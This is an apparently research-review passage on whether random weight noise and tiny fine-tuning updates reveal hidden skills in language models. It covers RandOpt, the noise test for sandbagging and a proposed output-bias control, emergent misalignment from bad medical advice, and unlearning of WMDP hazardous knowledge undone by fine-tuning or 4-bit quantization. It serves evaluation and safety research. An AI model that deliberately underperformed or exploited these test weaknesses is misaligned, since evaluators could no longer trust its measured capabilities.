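The noise test for sandbagging assumes that noise does little to improve an honest model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) reported that random noise in the weights often improves ordinary language models, and does so more often in larger ones. They concluded that many small changes to a well-trained model's weights produce "task experts", versions of the model that do better at some particular task. Other researchers have since obtained most of the same gains without changing the weights.

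### How common, instead of how near

Gan and Isola do not look for the shortest change that improves a model. They measure solution density, the probability that random noise raises the model's score by at least a margin m:

ρ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ].

Here θ is the list of all the weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is independent normal noise in every weight, as in the sandbagging test, with σ set to 0.001.

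Researchers made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models and added random noise to the copies' weights. As model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of copies that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0 to 64 percent on GSM8K. It rose from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The share of copies with larger improvements, such as 5 percent, also rose steadily with model size.

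If the score responds linearly to small weight changes, half of all random changes improve the model whatever it knows, so a share near one half is weak evidence of latent capabilities. The rise from almost nothing to about 60 percent may show mainly that large models, unlike small ones, tolerate this much noise. The density of changes that improve the score by at least a given positive margin is more informative.

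If the score changes linearly with the weights, density and distance determine each other. When the gradient of the score has norm g, the shortest change that gains m has norm m/g, and the density is the chance that a normal variable with standard deviation σ exceeds m/g. With σ = 0.001, a density of 16 percent means that the shortest sufficient change has norm 0.001, and a density of 2.3 percent means 0.002. The two measures can disagree when the response is not linear. For example, a single improved model very close to the original, with no other improved models around it, would give a short distance but a density of practically zero.

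### The size of the noise

The same noise has several sizes, depending on how it is measured. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.001 per weight looks tiny, but Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that its Euclidean norm over D weights is about σ√D. For 7 billion weights, the norm is 0.001 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 84.

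| What one measures | Size of the noise |
|---|---|
| Euclidean norm over all 7 billion weights | 84 |
| Euclidean norm within one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix | 4.1 |
| Largest factor by which that matrix of noise stretches a vector | 0.13 |
| Largest change to any single weight | 0.0065 |
| Typical component along one fixed direction | 0.001 |

The last row matters most if the response is linear. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, prove that the useful part of the noise, its component along the gradient, does not depend on the number of parameters. Picking the best of N random draws increases this component to roughly σ√(2 ln N), which is about 0.004 for 5,000 draws. A successful draw would then be a vector of length 84 with a useful component of about 0.004.

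The linear range can be narrow, however. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the linear part of the effect dominated at a σ of about 0.0001, and random changes became destructive at larger values. Gan and Isola's noise was ten times as strong, which fits their finding that it never helped a model of this size on GSM8K.

Solution density also depends on how the layers are scaled, so a model has no single density. In *Modular Norm RandOpt*, Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) gave each type of weight its own noise level, measuring the size of most matrices by the most they can stretch a vector. On GSM8K, a search with 25 such candidates beat one with 300 candidates that used equal noise everywhere. The higher density of good candidates explains only a 1.2- to 1.8-fold reduction in the number of candidates needed, not the twelvefold reduction observed. Most of the improvement came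 from how the correct answers were spread among the models that voted on the final answer.

### Search, selection and voting

Gan and Isola's search, called RandOpt, also ends in a vote. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003, and scores each copy on 200 training examples. The 50 best copies then answer every test question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer for each.

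On Countdown, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8 to 63.6 percent. In most settings, RandOpt matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same training computation, although the models trained with reinforcement learning gave only one answer per question. Much of the gain depends on the vote. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 43.2 percent, the best single copy scored 48.5 percent, and a vote among 50 copies scored 59.7 percent.

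Gan and Isola argue that the noisy copies are specialists. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks and found that the rankings agreed less in larger models. Their measure is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings, so it is near 0 when the same copies do well on every task and near 1 when the rankings are unrelated. It would also be near 1 if the copies differed mostly by luck, because luck on one test does not carry over to another. And if noise mainly damages small models, the more damaged copies of a small model will do worse on every task, which makes that model's rankings agree.

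They also checked how much of the improvement was formatting. GSM8K's strict marking requires the answer to follow a particular symbol. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the vote scored 86.7 percent. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly. The vote also lost 0.7 points. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the improvements. These figures imply a starting score of about 56 percent, whereas the main results give 79.8 percent for the same model, so formatting probably matters less in the main results. The 12.3 points also include any mistakes that voting alone would have corrected.

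### Similar gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues ran Gan and Isola's code and confirmed that the gains are real. They then asked how much of the network they had to disturb to get those gains.

On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 66.6 to 90.8 percent. Noise in any single block of layers produced much of this gain, and noise in any single component of the first block produced at least 85 percent of it. Noise in the query and key matrices, which affect the output only by shifting attention, had the smallest effects. In Qwen2.5-3B, noise in one bias vector in the first block raised the score by 27.5 points, compared with 40.3 for noise in the whole block. Random changes to one short vector are unlikely to encode a better method of arithmetic.

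Dufour and colleagues then added a random number to the score of every token in the vocabulary, without changing the weights. They drew one set of numbers for each "copy" and used it for every token of every answer. For OLMo the standard deviation was 2, so a number one standard deviation above average multiplies a token's probability, relative to that of a token with an average number, by e², or about 7.4. They kept selection and voting the same.

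The results on MATH-500 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct depend on the protocol. Every vote in the table has 50 voters.

| Source and protocol | No change | Noise in all weights | Random output bias | Sampling and voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and Isola, 5,000 candidates | 60.6% | 73.7% | – | 61.5% |
| Dufour and colleagues, longer answers, 1,000 candidates | 63.3% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Dufour and colleagues, longer answers, 5,000 candidates | 63.3% | 80.7% | – | 77.7% |
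| Dufour and colleagues, original protocol, 5,000 candidates | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |

The output bias scored 81.3 percent with 1,000 candidates and weight noise scored 80.7 percent with 5,000, a difference of only two of the 300 test problems. The last row is the fairest comparison, because both methods had the same budget and Dufour and colleagues used the original prompts, data and limit on answer length. The difference in that row is 2.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 5.3. Across 28 combinations of model and task under this protocol, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22. The output bias was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three, none of them reasoning tasks.

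Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a first-order argument. If ℓ(x) is the list of output scores for input x and J(x) is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, then

ℓ_noisy(x) ≈ ℓ(x) + σJ(x)ε.

Small weight noise therefore acts by shifting the output scores, wherever in the network it occurs. In tests on noisy copies of OLMo, the formula predicted 89.7 percent of the changes in the model's preferred next token at σ = 0.001, and 47.2 percent at σ = 0.004.

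This argument is weaker evidence than the experiments. Any smooth network is nearly linear for small enough changes, and a small fine-tuning step that taught the model something would pass the same test. Unlike the output bias, the shift σJ(x)ε also varies with the input, so weight noise could in principle help in ways that a fixed bias cannot. In the experiments, however, a fixed bias worked about as well, and in nine of twelve cases, combining the two kinds of noise did no better than the better of the two alone.

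### Why selecting and voting raise scores

Suppose 50 voters each have a 40 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 10 percent chance of giving each of six wrong answers. The most common answer will be right more than 99 percent of the time. This improvement only requires the voters' answers to vary, and ordinary random sampling from an unchanged model can provide that variation.

Gan and Isola had tested such a vote and got only 66.8 percent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0 percent with the same model and task, slightly more than the 91.8 percent they got with weight noise. It is unclear why the two vote results differ, but much of the case for nearby experts depended on the lower one.

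Weaker models also benefit from selection. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 24.9 percent on Countdown with sampling and voting, 33.2 percent with weight noise and 40.4 percent with the output bias. Selection requires randomness that stays fixed, so that a bias that did well on the 200 examples can be reused on new questions. Ordinary sampling doesn't allow this because it makes new random choices at every token.

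A weight change selected because it raises a model's score may not reflect a skill. On a chemistry test that asks for the class of a reaction, the same model rose from 6.3 to 31.9 percent with either kind of noise, which is exactly the score it would get by always naming the most common class.

Luck also inflates copies' scores on the examples used to select them. The best single copy of OLMo gained 11 points on the 200 Countdown examples used to select it, but only 2.4 points on new ones. On 200 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 67 percent has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the scores of 1,000 such models varied independently, the best would be about 11 points above 67 percent. Noisy copies share many of their answers, so luck probably adds less than 11 points. But on new questions the selected copies averaged 69.7 percent, only 0.3 points more than randomly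 chosen copies.

Better searches do not necessarily avoid this problem. Cendra and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next candidate. In one GSM8K run, the candidates' scores on the selection questions rose to 88 percent, but accuracy on new questions stayed near 68 percent after those scores passed about 80 percent. On MATH-500, the optimised models had the highest selection scores but did slightly worse than the unmodified model on new problems.

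### Whether experts lie nearby

Dufour and colleagues show that the reported gains do not require useful structure near the trained weights, but they concede that their results do not rule it out. Their largest language model has 7 billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola measured density in models with up to 32 billion. Weight noise may do something in larger models that an output bias cannot.

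One experiment counts against a simple version of the claim. If the selected copies had all moved in a shared useful direction, averaging their weights would keep that movement and cancel most of the noise. But the averaged OLMo model scored 62.0 percent on MATH-500, below the original's 63.3 percent. Experts in separate directions could still exist, because the average of several good solutions may not be good.

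The best evidence for a real expert is a single run in which Cendra and colleagues found a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that scored 34.5 percent on new Countdown questions without voting, compared with 15.5 percent for the original. Ten runs averaged 19.7 percent, and later attempts did not find that region of weight space again, even when they searched the same set of directions. Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, which examines a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, likewise argues that experts may be common but not easy to find. Nobody seems to have run an equally thorough search for a single output bias, so it is unclear whether reaching 34.5 percent required changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues got 56.1 percent from the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by sampling and voting.

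Gan and Isola do not seem to have replied in print, though Isola gave feedback on the paper by Dufour and colleagues. Gan and Isola's definition of an expert is compatible with that paper's findings, since it includes any altered model that does well on a benchmark, whether the model reasons better or just formats its answers better. The claim that many such experts lie near the trained weights is much weaker than the claim that many hidden skills do.

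### A control for the noise test

Gan and Isola considered whether their models had been sandbagging and the noise had undone it. They rejected this mainly because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 31.3 to 59.3 percent. They also cite a rise to 61.2 percent on GSM8K for the smallest Qwen model, but in their own results a different method reached that score, and RandOpt reached 54.1 percent.

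The OLMo argument is reasonable, but it implies that a large gain can occur in a model that is not hiding any capabilities, which is a problem for the noise test. The gains are not directly comparable, since the noise test takes the best single noisy model and does not combine models by voting. The results of Cendra and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they include the best of 200 random perturbations, though this is fewer than the roughly 500 attempts in the noise test. The table gives the improvement ratios. The middle column uses the same questions that were used to choose the best perturbation, as the noise test does.

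| Model and task | Ratio, selection questions | Ratio, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 2.11 | 1.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 1.84 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.07 | 1.02 |

Nobody trained or told these models to underperform. Yet on the questions used to select the noise, both Countdown ratios are far above 1.14, the highest ratio for any honest model in the original noise experiments. Most of the excess disappears on new questions, so a tester should choose the noise on one set of questions and measure the gain on another.

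Gains from better formatting or from a preference for common answers persist on new questions, so the tester needs a control that applies the same search, selection and any voting to changes in the outputs alone. The tester would freeze the suspected model, try as many random output biases as weight changes, keep the best and measure its gain on the new questions. If weight noise does no better than the output biases, its gain is little evidence that it disrupted anything inside the model.

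On a multiple-choice test, for example, an output bias that makes a model always choose the same letter would raise a sandbagging model's score to about chance. Weight noise that raises the score far above chance must be doing more than making the model favor one letter. The control could also miss real sandbagging, because an output bias might disrupt the sandbagging too, for instance by suppressing the words with which the model begins to plan a wrong answer. Equal gains from weight noise and an output bias would therefore not show that the model was honest.

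## Counting the parameters and bits that bring out a skill

Gan and Isola's random weight changes would have a norm of about 84 in a 7-billion-parameter model, but choosing the best of 5,000 adds only about 12 bits of information. Several recent measures are based on the amount of information in a change instead of its norm. A change can't supply more information than it contains, so if a few hundred bits bring out a broad skill, most of the skill must come from the model.

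### A hundred parameters

The simplest count is the number of parameters that training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, compares pretrained models with their fully fine-tuned versions. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. Low-rank adapters usually have far more trainable parameters. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), they recovered a median of 98 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning with 3 to 13 percent of the parameters, which would be hundreds of millions in a 7-billion-parameter model.

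A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered across task formats, subjects, and model families and sizes, including in reasoning models. The curve presumably uses the logarithm of the number of parameters, because on a linear scale, a curve through 50 percent at 100 parameters and 95 percent at 10,000 would put recovery at 49 percent with no training. On a logarithmic scale, the same two points imply about 81 percent at 1,000 parameters.

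One hundred 16-bit parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 characters of plain text. That is enough for an answer format or a short rule, but not for a body of facts. Specifying one of 1,000 cities takes about 10 bits, so 100 parameters could store at most 160 such answers. The practical limit is probably lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would store about 20 such answers.

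Restricting a change to a few parameters also tends to make it longer. If the model responds linearly, the best change to 100 weights out of 7 billion is about 8,400 times as long as the best change to all of them, according to the √(n/m) rule for random subspaces.

### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went smaller still. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

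W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the directions that W already stretches most, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share, so thirteen numbers can alter weights throughout the network. Doubling the value of each number doubles the norm of the change, but the thirteen numbers still occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

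Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95 percent. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests. The table gives the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | No training | Smallest update | Around 200 | 400 to 500 | All parameters |
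|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16) | 45.0% (252) | 46.1% (504) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13) | 53.2% (196) | 54.4% (392) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | – | 43.7% (196) | 52.8% (392) | 59.5% |

Thirteen parameters recovered 66 percent of the gain in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, while 16 recovered 29 percent in the smaller one. Factors other than model size also matter, since 196 parameters recovered 87 percent of the gain in one 7-billion-parameter model and 29 percent in the other.

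Some of the improvement may be in how the models present their answers. In the second experiment, the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training, 12 points more than in the first, and training 13 parameters raised its score by only 3.6 points. The experiments evidently tested the same model in different ways, and the difference between the two starting scores is nearly as large as the 15-point gain in the first experiment. The table's scores for no training and full training come from an earlier study by other researchers, so the recovered shares are approximate.

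The number of parameters needed also depends on how they are trained. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model to imitate written solutions, it scored 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and 84 percent with 120. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation makes a model store the wording of the solutions along with the method, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. So a large parameter count under imitation could reflect the style of the solutions, even if the model already had the skill.

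The count of 208 bits also doesn't measure the effort it took to find them. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems in three passes, with four answers per problem on each pass. That makes 90,000 answers, each marked right or wrong, or up to 90,000 bits of feedback. They also chose the best of seven learning rates.

### Bits absorbed during training

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a model absorbs from its training data, rather than how much it could store. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one of them, the sender, has the answers, or labels. The sender encodes the first label using the model's predictions and transmits it. Both people then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to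 the next one. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so likely labels take fewer bits than unlikely ones.

If cᵢ is the cost of the i-th label before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average cost per label on new questions, the excess description length is

EDL = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) − nL.

The sum covers only the first pass through the data, although training may continue for more passes before anyone measures L. Subtracting nL removes the uncertainty that remains after training, leaving the information the model has absorbed and can use on new questions.

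Suppose two models each start by guessing among four options, for a loss of 2 bits per label. Both end with a loss of 0.5 bits per label, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 71 percent. The first model reaches that loss after one example, while the second improves steadily over 100 examples.

| Bits | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| First label | 2 | 2 |
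| All 100 training labels | 51.5 | 125 |
| 100 new labels, final model | 50 | 50 |
| EDL | 1.5 | 75 |

These models' EDLs differ by a factor of 50, but their accuracy before and after training would not distinguish them. If the labels are random, each takes about 2 bits to encode both before and after training, so the EDL is about zero even if the model memorises them all. The EDL can become negative if training continues so long that the model gets worse on new questions.

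EDL is measured in bits rather than as a length, so it avoids the arbitrary scales that affect norms. But it depends on the training algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues stress. If a lower learning rate made the first model's improvement take 20 examples instead of one, its EDL would rise from 1.5 to about 15 bits, even though the starting model was the same. Rescaling the weights can also change the EDL, because it affects how fast a model trains.

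Donoway and colleagues argue that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a task. A model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. They add that even a yes-or-no label can give log m bits of information about which of m rules applies. This can be true of a surprising label. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" gives 10 bits and identifies the rule. But such labels are rare, and a yes-or-no label can't give more than one bit on average, because the information that two variables share never exceeds the entropy of either.

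Longer answers can contain much more information. Greenblatt and colleagues suggested this when they found that unlocking their locked models took far fewer mathematical solutions than multiple-choice answers. At 2 bits per token, a single 300-token solution contains 600 bits, as much as 300 one-letter answers at 2 bits each.

### Eliciting and teaching

If a model already has a skill, the first examples bring out most of it, so EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. For the first model in the table, it would be 1.5 bits with one example and 0.015 bits with 100.

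Donoway and colleagues model teaching as collecting a set of K separate concepts from randomly drawn examples. Each concept costs Δ extra bits until the model has seen it once. After n examples, the expected EDL is roughly

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and Δ = 2, EDL per example is about 0.09 bits after 10 examples, 0.60 after 179 and 0.20 after 1,000. It starts low because most new questions concern concepts the model has not yet seen. It rises as the examples cover more of the concepts, then falls once further examples mostly repeat them. This rise and fall is the proposed sign of teaching. Learning the answer format can hide this pattern by adding easy early progress, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens.

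In reported experiments, Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models showed the predicted patterns. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a skill such as multiplication in a different notation, so they knew the model had it. Training that had looked like teaching the skill then looked like eliciting it, and required 10 to 100 times less information. The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), reports the same contrast for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It also reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to elicit a skill.

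A small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of absorbed information per trained parameter when eliciting a skill, and at more than 1 bit when teaching one. At the eliciting rate, 100 parameters would absorb 1 to 10 bits, far below the 1,600 they could hold. Because eliciting uses its parameters much less fully than teaching does, parameter counts understate the difference between the two.

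The concept model also implies that the test can fail when the missing skill consists of a single concept. One example then teaches the whole skill, so EDL per example falls from the start, exactly as in eliciting. The test can identify a skill with many missing parts, but it can't distinguish a nearly complete skill from one that is already present.

EDL also measures prediction, which may not match behaviour. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters on conversations that follow multi-step procedures. The adapters had a lower loss on new conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 vs. 0.89) but also a lower task success score (2.54 vs. 4.11). They predicted greetings and other routine turns well, but did worse late in a conversation, where the right reply depends on everything that came before.

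### Twenty-nine examples and three sizes of model

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 29 written solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although their loss on new examples improved. A low-rank adapter of rank 1, the minimum, also helped the 32-billion-parameter model considerably, with 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters. The paper suggests that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

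That is plausible, but the failures of the smaller models don't show that they lack the skill. Morris and colleagues improved the same 7-billion-parameter chat model by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their best version solved 43 percent of the problems in AIME24, a difficult mathematics competition. Small models may imitate R1's long solutions poorly even when they can build on their own successful solutions.

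Twenty-nine examples and a rank-1 update are also larger than they sound. If each solution has 5,000 tokens at half a bit per token, the 29 solutions contain about 72,500 bits. The rank-1 update, at 0.03 percent of 32 billion parameters, has nearly 10 million parameters, which take up about 19 megabytes at 16 bits each. The solutions could therefore contain a fair amount of information about method, and the adapter has room to store it.

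### Broad and narrow harmfulness

Norm is still useful for comparing two changes to the same model, because both changes are made to weights of the same scale. Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on harmful examples from one subject makes a model harmful in general. After they fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

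Confining the harm to medicine was difficult. Mixing in good advice on other subjects either left the model broadly harmful or, with enough good advice, stopped it from learning the bad medical advice. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions outside medicine, measured by KL divergence, worked. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no harmful answers to the general questions. A model trained with a weaker penalty could also appear harmless on general questions, but scaling up its fine-tuned parameters revealed broad harmfulness.

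Soligo and colleagues then compared the broad and narrow solutions as steering vectors, rank-1 adapters and rank-32 adapters, all at layer 24. They scaled each solution to different norms and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the broad solutions. Noise perpendicular to the learned parameters also damaged the narrow solutions faster than the broad ones. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions became broad.

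They infer that training tends toward the broad solution because it is more stable and more efficient, meaning that it achieves a lower loss with a smaller norm. The broad solution would also take fewer bits to describe, since "give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice if the question is medical". But some of the difference in loss is unsurprising, because the narrow solutions were trained with an additional penalty, and adding such a term usually makes the original loss worse, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of the post. The return to broad harmfulness is unsurprising for the same reason, since further training without the penalty lowers the loss.

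Later evidence is mixed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules, tested on one model and subject, produced less broad harm at a similar or lower training loss, which fits the efficiency argument. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as brittle. The length of the answers in the training data explained most of why a few good examples seemed to remove the harmfulness almost at once. After making the lengths equal, researchers could push models back and forth between harmful and harmless behaviour.

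In any case, the comparison concerns the model's propensity for harm and not its ability to do it.

### The shortest program

One can also count everything a person must add to a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using the model. The program may contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so the definition measures all three on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length in general. As with the shortest perturbation, any program that works gives only an upper limit on the complexity.

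One study measured mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following in three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best results. After the developers' further training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. So a skill can be available in a pretrained model and still take a great deal of information to bring out, and later training can reduce the amount needed.

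A 151-kilobyte program is too long to show by itself where the skill came from. An image with 150,528 colour values, at one byte each, is the same size, and Englert and Lazić used perturbations of roughly that size to make random networks read handwritten digits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore also tested models with random weights. They could reach strong performance only after pretraining, which is much better evidence than the program's length that pretraining supplied something essential.

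### When few bits mean the skill was there

The argument is strongest when the change is tiny and the skill is broad. If 208 bits improve a model's answers to thousands of new questions that require many unrelated facts, the change can't have supplied those facts. The model already had them, and the change affected whether or how it used them.

A small perturbation is the weakest evidence of a latent skill when the missing piece is itself small. Someone who can shift letters along the alphabet but doesn't know by how many places can't read a coded message, and the missing number takes less than 5 bits. A model may likewise know every step of a recipe except the oven temperature. A few bits would complete such a skill, but saying that the model already had it would be misleading. An evaluator has to ask what the model was missing as well as how much information it needed.

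The number of bits in a weight change doesn't determine its norm, or vice versa. In a 7-billion-parameter model stored in BF16, changing only the last binary digit of each weight alters the weight by less than 1 percent, yet those digits can store 7 billion bits, or nearly 900 megabytes. The network might not be able to use them, but the small size of the change doesn't rule out that it added a large body of facts.

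The number of bits in an update does not measure how easily someone could bring out the skill. Finding a 26-byte update requires the model's weights, thousands of problems with known answers, and enough computing power to train on them. Once someone has found it, anyone with the same model can apply it without repeating the search.

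## Knowledge removed after training and knowledge never learned

A small update that makes a model answer correctly may have uncovered knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. Researchers can best tell which happened if they already know why the model was failing. Suppose two models do no better than guessing on a test of hazardous biology. The first learned about the subject in training, and its developers later suppressed that knowledge. The second never learned about it because its developers filtered the relevant documents out of the training data. If the size of the update needed for correct answers measures how close a model is to having the knowledge, the suppressed model should need a much smaller update.

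### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge of a particular subject from a finished model. One approach, gradient ascent, changes the weights so that text about the subject becomes less likely, usually while training on other text to limit damage to the model's other abilities. Another, called RMU, pushes the activations for text about the subject toward a random vector and is designed to keep the activations for other text unchanged.

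Many studies check the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced together with RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes WMDP as 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

A score above the 25 percent expected from guessing doesn't always reflect knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

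### How little restores suppressed knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biology knowledge. They tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of change to the activations or weights. Each attack had to work for all questions instead of just one. The table shows five of the unlearning methods, and its last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a test of conversation.

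| Model | WMDP biology | After best prompt | After best tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Prompts recovered much less of the knowledge, so someone testing the rerouted model by chatting with it would have seen almost no sign of what remained.

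*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar results. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, modest fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after unlearning with RMU and 30 after unlearning with a variant of RMU. Some other unlearned models regained little accuracy, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general capabilities.

The training text in such experiments is often about the forgotten subject, so the model could have learned something about that subject from the text, which it can't do from unrelated text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance after both unlearning methods they tested. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on either biology or cybersecurity also restored suppressed knowledge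 of the other. Biology papers contain hardly anything about computer security, so the fine-tuning must have weakened a suppression that covered both subjects.

### Rounding the weights

Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that storing an unlearned model's weights in 4 bits each tends to bring back forgotten text, even though compressing a model adds no information to it. Storing the weights in 8 bits each made little difference.

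*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the fact that 4-bit quantization can undo unlearning to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning keeps these changes small to protect the model's other abilities, but the steps between neighbouring values are about 16 times as wide in a 4-bit format as in an 8-bit one. If the 4-bit steps are 0.01 wide and the 8-bit steps 0.000625, a change of 0.0005 moves a weight to a different 4-bit value about 5 percent of the time and to a different 8-bit value about 80 percent of the time. Most weights in the 4-bit model are then the same as they would be without unlearning.

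This can't be the full explanation, because the 5 percent of weights that do move each move by 0.01, so the average change is still 0.0005. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) points out that small changes spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding. It traces part of the effect to the unlearning software, which stored the weights in BF16 during training. Rounding discarded any update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values, which froze 83 to 95 percent of the trained weights. The surviving changes were concentrated in weights near zero, where some 4-bit formats erase them. How easily compression restores the removed knowledge therefore depends partly on the number format the model's developers used.

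Compression can distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) includes a model retrained without the news articles or books to be unlearned. Compressing it to 4 bits changed its two scores for remembering the news articles by −0.2 and +2.8 points, and its two scores for the books fell. However, an unlearned model that shows no recovery of the knowledge after compression may still retain it, because unlearning may simply have changed its weights more.

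### Models that never read the material

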